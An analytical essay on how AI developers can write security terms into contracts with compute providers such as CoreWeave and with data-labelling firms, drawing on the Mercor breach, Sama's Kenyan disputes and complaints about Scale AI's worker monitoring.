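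Meta is responsible for all activity on its account (3(b)) and any unauthorised access to it (3(e)). CoreWeave accepts no liability for data lost through the actions of anyone using Meta's account or passwords, "whether authorized or not" (4(f)). If a CoreWeave technician leaked a password and a thief used it, Meta would have to argue that this exclusion did not apply. OpenAI would not have to, because its version makes an exception for losses caused by staff of CoreWeave or a subcontractor (4(e)).

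CoreWeave must meet the standards in OpenAI's Exhibit E and protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own. It must also keep up with the standards that recognised bodies publish for similar cloud services (4(g)), and it guarantees that its subcontractors will comply (7(b)). These terms still leave room for argument, because a provider can match its peers and still have weak security if theirs is weak too.

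The main text of Meta's contract with CoreWeave requires an environment that meets "the standards of industry practice" (5(a)) and names hardly any controls besides encryption in storage and transit. CoreWeave also promises not to reduce security materially (8(c)), but if it does, Meta's only remedies are to end the contract and recover its prepaid fees.

Neither main text requires background checks on staff who can touch the machines. OpenAI's requires "sufficient experience, skills, and expertise" (2(a)), but someone who intends to steal could also meet that standard. A developer needs a clause that defines who counts as having access, especially since people have disputed whether a cloud company's technicians are insiders under Anthropic's policy.

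Meta and OpenAI can both veto CoreWeave's subcontractors. Meta's veto covers any subcontractor, and CoreWeave must make each one agree to the duties that apply to it (8(d)). OpenAI's veto covers only work materially related to the service and doesn't apply to CoreWeave's affiliates, but CoreWeave is liable for everything its subcontractors do (13(h)). A developer would want both protections, so that subcontractors are bound by the duties and the developer can sue CoreWeave if they fail to meet them. The contract should also state whether a landlord that supplies guards counts as a subcontractor, because the main text of neither contract settles this.

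### Location, inspection and notice

Neither main text limits where CoreWeave may keep the customer's data, though the order forms might. When Anthropic rented capacity from CoreWeave in April 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive said the data centres were in the US, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude (4)* (2026). A customer can't enforce a statement like that unless the contract repeats it. A location clause should list the buildings and require the customer's consent for a move. It should also cover backups and remote administration, because a machine's location in Texas protects it less if an engineer abroad can log in.

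The main texts don't give either customer a right to inspect a data centre. OpenAI can ask for information about the security standards (4(g)) and can test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, provided that it takes reasonable care and shares the results (4(b)). The right to test is valuable, since NVIDIA (2024) lets customers test its cloud only with prior written approval and in coordination with its own security team. But remote tests won't find physical security failures, such as a door propped open.

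Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's information if CoreWeave fails to cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices (5(b)). In practice, that would mean removing the data from machines Meta is paying for. Customers on standard terms get less. Under CoreWeave's *Data Processing Agreement* (2024), they can obtain certificates and summaries of audit reports, and can send one questionnaire a year. The annex for describing security measures lists none, and CoreWeave instead offers documentation on request.

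CoreWeave must report a security incident to OpenAI "without undue delay" (4(h)) and to Meta "immediately" (5(b)). Both clauses also set a final deadline, which CoreWeave has not made public. The reporting period starts when CoreWeave becomes aware of the incident under OpenAI's contract, and when it discovers the incident under Meta's. Neither clause mentions when a subcontractor finds out, so a developer's contract should treat a subcontractor's knowledge as the provider's.

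The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. OpenAI's definition covers the loss or exposure of its confidential information, and unauthorised entry to a subcontractor's facilities (1(o)). It doesn't mention entry to CoreWeave's own facilities, so if an intruder got into a CoreWeave hall and nobody could show that data had leaked, CoreWeave could argue that it had nothing to report. Meta's definition covers a failed safeguard only if it amounts to a breach under privacy and security laws (1(r)), which may not help when the data is a model. Microsoft sets a better trigger for its own suppliers, who must also treat a weakness as an incident if an attacker is reasonably likely to exploit it.

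### Changing the requirements later

OpenAI can ask for stricter security during the contract. CoreWeave must agree unless the change is technologically or commercially impracticable, and may charge its costs plus a margin similar to that on its other services (2(b) and 4(g)). This is weaker than a right to order upgrades at that price, because both parties must still agree on an order form and sign it. If CoreWeave calls a request impracticable and OpenAI disagrees, they must meet within 10 days to look for an alternative, but the public text has no rule for who decides if they can't find one.

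Meta has no comparable right. If CoreWeave finds a request feasible, it "may choose" to carry it out for a fee (2(b)). CoreWeave can also change or remove parts of the service, as long as it keeps its promise not to materially reduce security. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave can replace hardware only with a close equivalent that doesn't harm security, and it needs OpenAI's consent to change a technical specification. If the order form lists the location as a specification, OpenAI could refuse a move to another building.

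Smaller customers have little protection against changes to their contract terms. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) lets the company amend them without notice and advises customers to check the page regularly.

### Results and efforts

Some of these clauses require CoreWeave to achieve a result, and others only require it to try. If CoreWeave promises to delete a file by Friday and the file is still there on Saturday, it has broken its promise. If it promises reasonable efforts to delete the file, the customer must also show that CoreWeave didn't try hard enough, and CoreWeave holds most of the evidence. New York law governs both contracts, and New York courts have no fixed definition of "best efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts".

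| Matter | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of customer data | Result, except where the law compels access (4(a)) | Result, with exceptions for running the service and investigating security or technical problems (3(d), 4(d)) |
| Subcontractors' compliance with security standards | Result (7(b)) | Effort: "appropriate steps" (4(e)) |
| Reporting an incident | Result, by a withheld deadline (4(h)) | Result, by a withheld deadline (5(b)) |
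| Warning of changes to the service | Result: consent needed for technical specifications (2(b)) | Effort: "commercially reasonable" (2(b)) |
| Restoring service after an event outside CoreWeave's control | Effort: "commercially reasonable" (13(c)), or "best efforts" if it has suspended service (2(d)) | Effort: "commercially reasonable" (15(b)) |

OpenAI got firmer promises in most rows, but if an attacker defeats controls that fully meet Exhibit E, CoreWeave may still have kept its promise to comply with security standards. In a third customer contract, CoreWeave went further and agreed to cover outsiders' claims over any security incident, except to the extent that the customer or its users or representatives caused it. That customer doesn't have to prove that CoreWeave broke a rule.

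### Making a requirement testable

Suppose a contract requires "industry-standard security". A technician leaves the provider at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the technician's badge still works at 9 a.m. on Monday. To prove a breach, the developer would need expert witnesses to describe how quickly other data centres cancel badges, and the provider would find experts who disagreed. A drafter can avoid this by naming a control, setting a deadline, specifying the evidence and stating the consequence of failure:

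> When a person stops working at the Site, the Provider shall disable all of that person's badges and accounts within one hour after their last shift. By the fifth day of each month, the Provider shall send the Developer an export from its access-control system showing the time of each leaver's last shift and the time each badge and account stopped working. The Provider shall credit the Developer 1% of that month's fees for each late removal. Three late removals within six months are a material breach that the Provider cannot cure.

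A court could now decide the case by comparing two times. The badge worked for at least 63 hours, so the provider owes the credit. The developer would also find the problem in the monthly export instead of relying on luck, and a missing export would itself be a breach. The credit needs to be a plausible estimate of the harm, because New York courts can refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

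The same method works for other vague requirements. The figures below are examples.

| Vague wording | Control and deadline | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate physical security" | Two vetted people present whenever anyone opens a server | Door log and camera footage, kept for 90 days | Developer may halt repairs until the provider supplies the second person |
| "Prompt notice" | Phone call within four hours after the provider or a subcontractor learns of an intrusion or an exploitable flaw | Call record, then a written account within 24 hours | Fee credit for each late hour |
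| "Secure deletion" | Provider wipes and shreds every disk that held weights before it leaves the building | Certificate listing serial numbers | Provider pays for an independent search for the missing disk |

Compute companies already write contract terms this way for delivery. Cape Fear Advisors describes a June 2026 contract under which SpaceX had to give Google access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips by 30 September. If it failed, Google could end the contract after a further month or take fewer chips for a lower fee. CoreWeave's standard terms count downtime by the minute and credit customers up to half of a month's bill. Nothing similar applies to security. To get a downtime credit, a customer must claim within ten days and supply its own log files. That procedure would not work for badge access, because only the provider has the badge logs.

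A provider can comply with a precise clause, such as a deadline for cancelling badges, and still have guards who sleep on duty. A control that was strong when the parties signed may also be useless two years later. The developer should therefore keep a general standard alongside the specific controls, as OpenAI did in section 4(g), and state that meeting the controls doesn't excuse a failure to meet the standard.

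### The liability cap and a stolen model

A liability cap limits how much one side can owe the other. Both contracts have a general cap and a separate one for security failures (OpenAI's 8(a) and Meta's 9(a)), and CoreWeave withheld all four amounts. Both contracts also exclude liability for most indirect losses, including lost revenue (8(b) and 9(b)). New York courts usually treat profits a company would have made from its own customers as indirect losses.

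An example shows how these terms interact. CoreWeave valued its May 2025 deal with OpenAI at up to $4 billion. Spread over an assumed four years, the full amount is $1 billion a year. CoreWeave's standard terms cap its liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and ConductAtlas quotes the same cap in the terms of the chip company Cerebras. If a large customer negotiated double that for security failures, the cap would be $2 billion.

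Now suppose a thief copies the weights because the provider ignored one of its security standards. The developer loses an assumed $4 billion: $50 million to investigate and rebuild its systems, $150 million in fines and claims from customers whose conversations the thief also took, and $3.8 billion in profit lost to cheap copies of its model.

| Terms | What happens to the claim | Developer recovers |
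|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's standard terms | CoreWeave doesn't promise that the service is secure | Probably nothing |
| Meta's contract | Counts as a security failure, with lost profits excluded | $50 million, and perhaps some of the $150 million |
| OpenAI's contract, if the theft is only a security failure | Lost profits excluded, but CoreWeave covers outsiders' claims | $200 million |
| A contract that allows lost profits but keeps the cap | Cap applies | $2 billion |
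| OpenAI's contract, if the theft is also a breach of confidentiality | No cap, and indirect losses allowed | Up to $4 billion |

The cap matters in only one row. In the second and third rows, the exclusion of lost profits removes 95% of the loss before the cap applies, so a developer that negotiated an increase in the cap from $2 billion to $3 billion would gain nothing.

The most money depends on whether a theft of weights breaches the duty of confidentiality, because liability for that breach is uncapped in both contracts. Section 9(c) of Meta's contract provides that a breach of the privacy or security sections isn't a breach of confidentiality, but OpenAI's contract has no such provision. CoreWeave would argue that a separate cap for security failures would be pointless if every theft also counted as an uncapped breach of confidentiality. OpenAI could reply that the security cap would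 still apply to attacks that destroy data or halt the machines without revealing anything. It could also point to section 8(b), which treats damages from disclosure of its data as direct losses if a breach of confidentiality caused them. The wording seems to favour OpenAI, but it would still have to prove that CoreWeave had failed to protect the information carefully enough, and show its lost profits with reasonable certainty.

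A cap based on past fees is also smallest at the start of the contract. If the theft happened after three months, the developer would have paid $250 million, so a cap of twice the fees paid would be $500 million instead of $2 billion. A drafter can prevent this by setting the cap at a fixed sum or a multiple of the fees the developer has committed to pay, whichever is higher. Both contracts cap total liability, so an earlier claim may use up part of the cap. The developer can ask for a separate cap for stolen weights that other claims don't reduce.

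### Suspension and termination

CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a legal order, agreed maintenance, an event outside its control or unpaid bills (2(d) and 11(a)). If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave can't end the contract and can only claim compensation for the resulting lawsuits (9(c)). These limits give OpenAI reliable service, but they also prevent CoreWeave from acting as a check on OpenAI. The security standards let OpenAI request a suspension, which could help it halt a training run, though the procedure isn't public.

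CoreWeave can restrict Meta's service at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its network (2(d)). A developer might accept such a term for safety reasons, since the provider could isolate an infected machine without waiting for permission. The developer should ask for a phone call before any shutdown and a guarantee that nobody will open or move its disks while the service is down.

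Either customer can terminate if CoreWeave commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within a withheld number of days (10(b) and 11(b)). OpenAI must wait longer if CoreWeave is using its best efforts to fix the breach and can do so within a second withheld period. Time to fix a breach is sensible for a cooling fault, but nobody can undo the theft of a model, and the public text of these clauses doesn't provide a faster exit for it. After termination, OpenAI can keep using the machines for a transition period while it moves (10(e)). It can also drop an order if war, disaster or another outside event stops the service for 30 days (13(c)).

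The provider may also change owners. Meta can end its contract if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave (15(e)). CoreWeave can transfer OpenAI's contract to a buyer without consent (13(g)), although the same clause later mentions the customer's consent to a change of control, and a withheld sentence between the two provisions may reconcile them. A developer that rents from an independent company to avoid renting from its rivals needs a right to leave like Meta's.

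Deletion terms determine what data remains on the machines afterwards. OpenAI has a zero-retention policy (4(f)), and if CoreWeave terminates the contract, CoreWeave must remove OpenAI's information before selling or reusing the servers (10(d)). Meta has to request deletion and then wait for a recovery period to end (4(g)). For customers on standard terms, the recovery period may last up to 30 days, and deletion may then take up to 180 more.

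Security duties also need to outlast the contract. The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave do, but the list of surviving clauses (10(f)) omits the duty to report incidents. If CoreWeave discovered a year after the contract ended that someone had copied the weights, OpenAI would have to argue that the duty survives by its nature. Meta's survival clause (11(d)) is meant to list the sections that continue, but the section numbers are missing. Such mistakes can occur even in contracts worth billions of dollars, so a developer should check survival clauses as carefully as the price.

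### What bargaining power decides

CoreWeave's contract wording varies by customer. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* compares Meta's data clause with the version in another CoreWeave contract. The other customer removed the words "whether authorized or not" and made CoreWeave's exemption apply only when the customer's side was solely to blame for a loss. It also won help exporting its data when it left.

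Bargaining power only partly explains why OpenAI's terms are stronger than Meta's. CoreWeave can more easily promise to stay out of a customer's data when the customer runs the software, as on bare-metal machines. OpenAI also signed 17 months after Meta. But CoreWeave had good reason to want OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft had been its largest customer in both 2023 and 2024, and a second very large one would make it less dependent on Microsoft.

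Scarce chips weaken the buyer mainly by making delay expensive. Suppose a security clause would cut the yearly chance of the $4 billion theft from 2% to 1%, saving the developer an average of $40 million a year, or $160 million over four years. If negotiating the clause takes two months and each month without the chips costs $100 million in lost business, the developer does better to sign without it. If the developer could rent other chips in the meantime and lose only $10 million a month, it would hold out. A shortage also strengthens the provider's position, because another buyer will take machines that would stand idle during negotiations in a glut. The calculation leaves out harm to people whom the thief attacks with the stolen model, so a developer that considers only its own losses will give up the clause too easily.

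A right to leave gives a customer limited leverage over security. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, signed in May 2026 for $1.25 billion a month, let either party leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic could use this right to press for better security only if it had another provider to move to, and SpaceX could respond by giving notice itself. Under CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum*, customers covered by the EU law may leave on two months' notice but still owe all the fees on their active orders, so the right is worth little to a customer with years left to pay. Lenders probably make providers less willing to loosen these terms. CoreWeave, for example, borrows against its customers' contracts, and a bank will want those customers to be locked in.

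A developer short of chips should therefore ask first for terms that are easy for the provider to accept, such as badge records, a wider definition of an incident, or the removal of a sentence like Meta's 9(c). It can ask for more burdensome terms when the provider wants a larger order. When Meta committed another $21 billion in March 2026, it could have put stronger security terms in the order form, which overrides the 2023 text. CoreWeave hasn't published the order form, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta did.

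## Controlling data-labelling firms

Developers have more bargaining power with labelling firms than with compute providers. A single client may supply most of the work in a labelling firm's office, so the developer can usually write the terms. Checking that the firm follows them is harder, because many people do the work on separate screens, some of them at home. Monitoring these workers closely would help, but it also makes the developer look like their employer, with an employer's legal duties.

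### What OpenAI asks of its subcontractors

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026, updated 26 June) form part of its contracts with firms that do consulting, support and similar work for it. OpenAI doesn't mention labelling firms in them, and its contracts with those firms are not public. But the measures show what a leading developer wants from outside firms that handle its data, and a labelling contract could include most of them.

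OpenAI can check some of these rules without leaving its own office, mainly those that concern its own systems.

| Requirement | What OpenAI can check from afar | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| List everyone on the job 15 days before it starts, and update the list within 24 hours of a change | Whether the accounts on its own systems match the list | Whether the person at the keyboard is the person on the list |
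| Remove access when someone leaves | Accounts on its own systems, where the firm must report a departure within two hours | Accounts on the firm's systems, where the firm has one business day |
| Verify identities and search criminal records | Copies of the evidence, on request | Whether the firm searched everywhere the person had lived |
| Encrypt connections to a current standard | Servers that anyone can reach from the internet | Connections inside the firm's network |
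| Report a security incident within 24 hours of learning of it | Whether the notice was late, once the facts are known | Incidents that the firm misses or hides |
| Keep staff off similar work for another AI lab, unless OpenAI agrees | Almost nothing, since rivals don't share their staff lists | Nearly all of it |
| Ban personal email and messaging for confidential data, and keep desks and screens clear | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

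Under its contract with OpenAI, the firm must keep security logs for at least a year and hand them over when asked. It must also hire outsiders to test its defences and obtain an independent assessment of its security. These documents are only partial evidence of compliance, because the firm writes the logs and pays the assessors. Similarly, a certificate that it wiped a disk does not prove that nobody copied the disk first. OpenAI may also inspect the firm's records and offices during the contract and for a year afterwards.

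Many of the other rules matter less if the labelling firm may not move a customer's data out of systems the customer manages without the customer's written approval. If the firm's workers did everything on the customer's own systems, the customer would have its own record of who opened which file, and a thief who broke into the firm would find much less. A worker could still photograph the screen with a phone.

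The measures protect OpenAI's information. They don't cover working hours, pay or counselling, so a firm could meet all of them while harming its staff.

### The Mercor breach

In the spring of 2026, intruders tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI services, and through it got into Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists to write training data. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* links the tampering to a group called TeamPCP. Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, claimed responsibility for the breach at Mercor and posted samples of what it said it had stolen.

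The samples referred to Mercor's Slack messages and ticketing system, and included two videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems talking with people who worked through its platform. Mercor's spokesperson did not say whether anyone had taken customers' or workers' data. A client would probably worry most about the Slack messages, because a labelling firm's staff may use them to explain how to grade an answer. The published accounts do not establish that the thieves obtained any client's instructions.

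Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other AI labs reconsidered theirs. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some also allege that, in its ordinary business, Mercor monitored workers' computers and shared the results with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Clients should worry about the second allegation, because their training data could contain other companies' secrets. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims and says it complies with the law.

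The breach did Mercor little lasting commercial damage. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company was telling investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice the October 2025 figure, though talks were at an early stage. Its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it had just bought Deeptune, another AI-training company. Customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving, but only Meta is known to have stopped work with Mercor, which grew despite losing that business.

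### Which terms would have helped

LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October, which its makers have described in detail. In May someone at the company had accidentally published a master key in a public code repository. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, dates the infected version to 21 October. It was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon passwords to see which AI models they gave access to.

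Comparing OpenAI's measures with that timetable gives a rough idea of what similar terms could have done for Mercor's clients. The comparison is hypothetical because Mercor's contracts are not public.

The deadlines for fixing flaws would not have helped. OpenAI allows 15 days to fix critical flaws, and the infected version was available for only two hours. Firms that installed every update immediately were more likely to be infected. Waiting a few days before installing new releases, except urgent security fixes, would have been safer because somebody else would probably have found the malicious code in the meantime. An independent assessment would not have helped much either, since an assessor reviews how a firm has run its controls and can't check software the firm downloads later.

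Notice within 24 hours would have come too late to stop the attacker, but it would have let clients cancel any passwords they shared with the firm and let workers watch for fraud.

Keeping the work on the developer's own systems would have helped most. To protect against a breach like Mercor's, a rule requiring this would also have to cover the places where people discuss the work, such as chat channels and recorded calls. The developer could provide the chat system.

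OpenAI's retention rule might have made the damage worse. The firm must keep confidential data, which OpenAI defines to include personal data and staffing records, for seven years unless the contract or a project's data plan sets another period. A business might want old records for tax or legal disputes, but a worker's face video can be stolen for as long as the firm keeps it. A labelling contract could require the firm to delete the video once it has confirmed the worker's identity, and to keep only a note that the worker passed.

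A repayment clause covers only part of the loss. OpenAI's, for example, requires the firm to reimburse its reasonable costs of putting things right, such as customer notices and credit monitoring, subject to any liability cap. That would not compensate a developer whose rival had read its grading instructions. No contract with Mercor could have made LiteLLM's makers cancel a key, because they were not a party to it. A developer can at most require the labelling firm to limit what each piece of outside software can access.

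### Footage from Meta's glasses

Sama's problems began with the material its client sent. Workers in its Nairobi office labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a built-in camera. On 27 February 2026 Swedish newspapers published an investigation into what those workers saw. One worker described a man leaving his glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and undressed, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that workers also saw bank cards, pornography and people in bathrooms. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an inquiry on its own initiative.

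Stricter security at Sama could not have kept its workers in Nairobi from seeing footage of a stranger undressing. Only Meta could have removed such footage before it reached them. A developer that sends personal recordings to a labelling firm should therefore treat its own screening of them as one of its main controls.

The workers who described the footage also broke their confidentiality clauses, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli pointed out to PressAfrik. Clauses that stop workers from selling a developer's secrets can also stop them from reporting harm to the public. A developer can reduce this conflict by letting workers report safety or legal problems to it and to regulators without penalty, whatever else they have signed.

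On 16 April Sama announced it would make 1,108 people redundant because Meta had ended a major contract. It said it had tried to keep the work and failed, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). People disagree about Meta's reason. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, presented the exit as routine and said clients' projects evolve. HapaKenya speculated that Meta wanted to distance itself from the place where the privacy violations had allegedly happened. A rumour spread among staff that colleagues had caused the layoffs by talking to the press. Casilli thought years of lawsuits had already made Sama a "poisoned" partner. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, gave Sama 3 out of 10, according to PressAfrik.

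The timing fits most of these accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. Whatever Meta intended, the sequence of events may discourage other workers from speaking up. One former employee told PressAfrik that people at Sama who reported problems could quickly become targets.

Sama began to wind down and sell its assets in November, and blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). When a labelling firm liquidates, its clients face the question of what happens to its files. Firms that help failed start-ups close now sell the start-ups' code, emails and Slack histories to AI companies. One such service has handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Google outbid Mercor for the bankrupt Spirit Airlines'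 data, including 176,000 employee records, and paid $10 million.

A labelling firm's messages could interest a buyer because they may show how a leading developer trains its models, though no published account suggests that Sama's records are for sale. A confidentiality clause gives the developer grounds to object to a sale if it hears about the sale in time. It would be safer to have the firm delete material at the end of each project, before a liquidator could take charge of it.

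### When supervision makes a client the employer

OpenAI's work with Sama shows what can happen when a client leaves working conditions to its contractor. In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers said that the counselling didn't help and that pressure to be productive made it hard to attend. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, and that pay and mental health were Sama's responsibility. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse tasks without penalty and would have a limit on how much explicit material they saw. If so, OpenAI's expectations were sensible, but it had no good way of knowing whether Sama met them.

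A client that read individual workers' records and set their hours might have found out sooner, but it would also have been acting like an employer. Many courts decide who employs a worker by looking at who controls the work, whatever the contracts call the parties. The FAA takes a similar approach when deciding who operates a leased aircraft. A client that a court treats as an employer may owe compensation for unfair dismissal and for injuries, including psychological ones.

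Content moderators in Kenya have sued over whether Meta is responsible for the conditions of workers employed by its contractor, Sama. The moderators decided which posts Facebook should remove. Their job differs from data labelling, but both involve looking at disturbing material and applying a client's rules. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, and more joined them later. They argued that Meta was responsible because it controlled parts of their work and benefited from it. Meta argued that Sama was the employer.

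In June 2023 Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court found, in an interim ruling, that Meta was the moderators' true employer and Sama its agent. The judge reasoned that Meta supplied the work and the digital workspace, set the performance standards and paid them through Sama. An interim ruling protects the parties until trial, and the trial judge can reach a different conclusion.

Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument on 20 September 2024, so the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya, though they must still prove their case.

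As far as the reports cited here show, no court has finally decided whether Meta employed the moderators. In April 2026 allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 moderators, but the order it describes is procedural. The court told Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for questioning about a sworn statement she had made for the company, and said it would set a hearing date later. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard, in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026), described Motaung's case as ongoing that month. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, was still covering an open dispute on 17 November.

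The June 2023 reasoning creates a problem for security as well as for labour costs. Giving workers a locked-down workspace run by the developer is probably the best protection against a theft like the one at Mercor, but the judge counted the workspace as evidence that Meta was the employer. Several of OpenAI's measures, such as approving who works for another lab, also risk making the developer look like the employer. The table roughly ranks the steps from least to most employer-like, though courts in different countries weigh these facts differently.

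| What the developer does | What it gains | How a court might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects finished batches | Accurate data | Ordinary buying |
| Limits hours for everyone and pays for counselling | Less harm to workers | A condition of purchase, though it does touch on working conditions |
| Receives a list of names and can refuse a person | Vetted staff | A client that helps to choose who works |
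| Supplies the workspace | Its own access records, and fewer files at the firm | Evidence that the workers work inside the client's business |
| Bars people from working for rivals | Protection for its methods | A client on which the workers depend for their income |
| Sets daily targets and scores each worker | Speed and consistency | Direct control over how people do the job |

A developer can drop the steps near the bottom and lose little security. It can judge results by the batch and let the firm set individual targets. It should be much more reluctant to give up the workspace, the list of names or the limit on hours, since these prevent theft and injury. Keeping them may lead a court to call the developer an employer, but it can estimate that cost and include it in the price of the work. Meta was sued even though it had formally kept its distance.

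Kenya's parliament may soon change the rules for outsourcing firms. Less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, the government's side in the Senate published a bill that would rewrite them. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take the company to court again, but Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) points out that the bill was still before parliament. Business groups wanted responsibility to stay mainly with the outsourcing firm, while workers wanted companies that control or benefit from their work to share it.

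The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026. Its majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, said the bill would recognise remote workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that firms like Sama would have to answer workers' claims, while Meta and other clients would in effect escape them. Both could be true, since workers could gain a clear employer but lose the chance to sue a richer client. In June, a judge dismissed a case that 36 digital workers had brought to stop the bill, because parliament had not yet passed it (The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The bill was still waiting for Ruto's signature in late September, and it was not among the six he signed in late November, according to KBC's *Ruto assents to six Bills on Public Finance,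 Pensions and Social Protection*. If he signs it, the courts may have to decide whether it affects the moderators' existing claims.

Such a law would let a client supervise closely with little risk of becoming the employer, which should make good security easier. It would also remove one of the client's main reasons to care whether the workers come to harm. Sama's liquidation shows the weakness of making the outsourcing firm solely responsible, because workers who can sue only that firm may have to claim alongside its other creditors.

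### Protecting the people who label

Protecting annotators, the people who label data, is a safety requirement like any other, but the client and the firm see very different evidence of whether it is met. When Sama announced the redundancies, it said that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. A former moderator in the court case said that the petitioners had so far received no mental health care. These statements may describe different people and periods, but a client that relied on Sama's would not have learned of the moderator's account.

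How a developer pays a labelling firm can matter more than the rules it sets. Suppose it pays the firm $0.50 for each violent passage rated, and a worker rates 20 passages an hour for a $4 wage. Each hour of rating brings in $10 and leaves the firm $6 after the wage. An hour of counselling brings in nothing, and the firm still pays the wage and perhaps $10 for the counsellor. It loses $14, which leaves it $20 worse off than if the worker had kept rating. The firm therefore has a strong incentive to let rating targets crowd out counselling.

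If the developer instead pays $10 for every hour a worker is on duty, including counselling, and covers the counsellor's fee, the firm makes $6 an hour whether the worker is labelling or in counselling. The firm then has no reason to discourage anyone from going, and the developer doesn't have to give workers orders. If one hour in every 20 goes to counselling, the developer's bill for those 20 hours rises from $190 to $210, or about 11%.

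Paying by the hour rewards slow work and invented hours. The developer would want some way to check the hours worked, and the firm may respond by using monitoring software.

Psychological care for workers also has to continue after the contract ends, because harm can appear or worsen once the work is over. A labelling firm that goes into liquidation may stop paying for counselling. The developer could pay an independent clinic in advance to treat workers for, say, two years after they leave, and ask it to report only how many people it treated. That would give the developer a figure that didn't come from the labelling firm. If nobody used the clinic for six months on a project full of violent material, the developer should suspect that the firm hadn't told its workers about the clinic.

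Kenya is also considering duty-of-care standards for worker safety and wellbeing that would cover AI companies as well as outsourcing firms, according to Radio Generation's *data annotation news*. If those standards apply to foreign clients, they would have the opposite effect from the outsourcing bill.

### Monitoring software on workers' computers

Many annotators work at home on their own computers, where nobody can check badges or desks in person, so labelling platforms use software instead. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this practice in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints concern Outlier, a Scale AI platform on which more than 900,000 freelancers produce training data. Scale AI's clients include OpenAI and Google, and Meta owns 49% of the company.

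The complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be rebuilt into a video of the whole work session, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Workers also had to send identity documents and face videos to a verification company, Persona, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to the complaints, got no answer.

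Scale AI replied the next day that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate. It said it told workers about its practices, obtained their consent, and used standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A separate tool, which workers choose to switch on, records screen activity on certain projects, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

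Scale AI's reply is strongest on identity checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, and one advertisement showed an Outlier dashboard. If the person who passed the background check has sold the account, a staffing list like OpenAI's doesn't show who is doing the work. A face check at the start of a session would expose some of these sales without requiring a permanent store of face videos. But Outlier's policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026).

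Screen recording is harder to justify. Under terms Outlier published in August, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects, and Outlier warns that this may capture private messages. Screenshots can confirm that somebody worked the hours they claimed, but they do little to stop a determined thief, who can photograph the screen with a phone. They also create a second copy of whatever the developer wanted to protect, and screenshots of workers' computers are among the data Mercor allegedly lost. A developer that asks for screenshots should treat them as confidential data and make the firm delete them within days.

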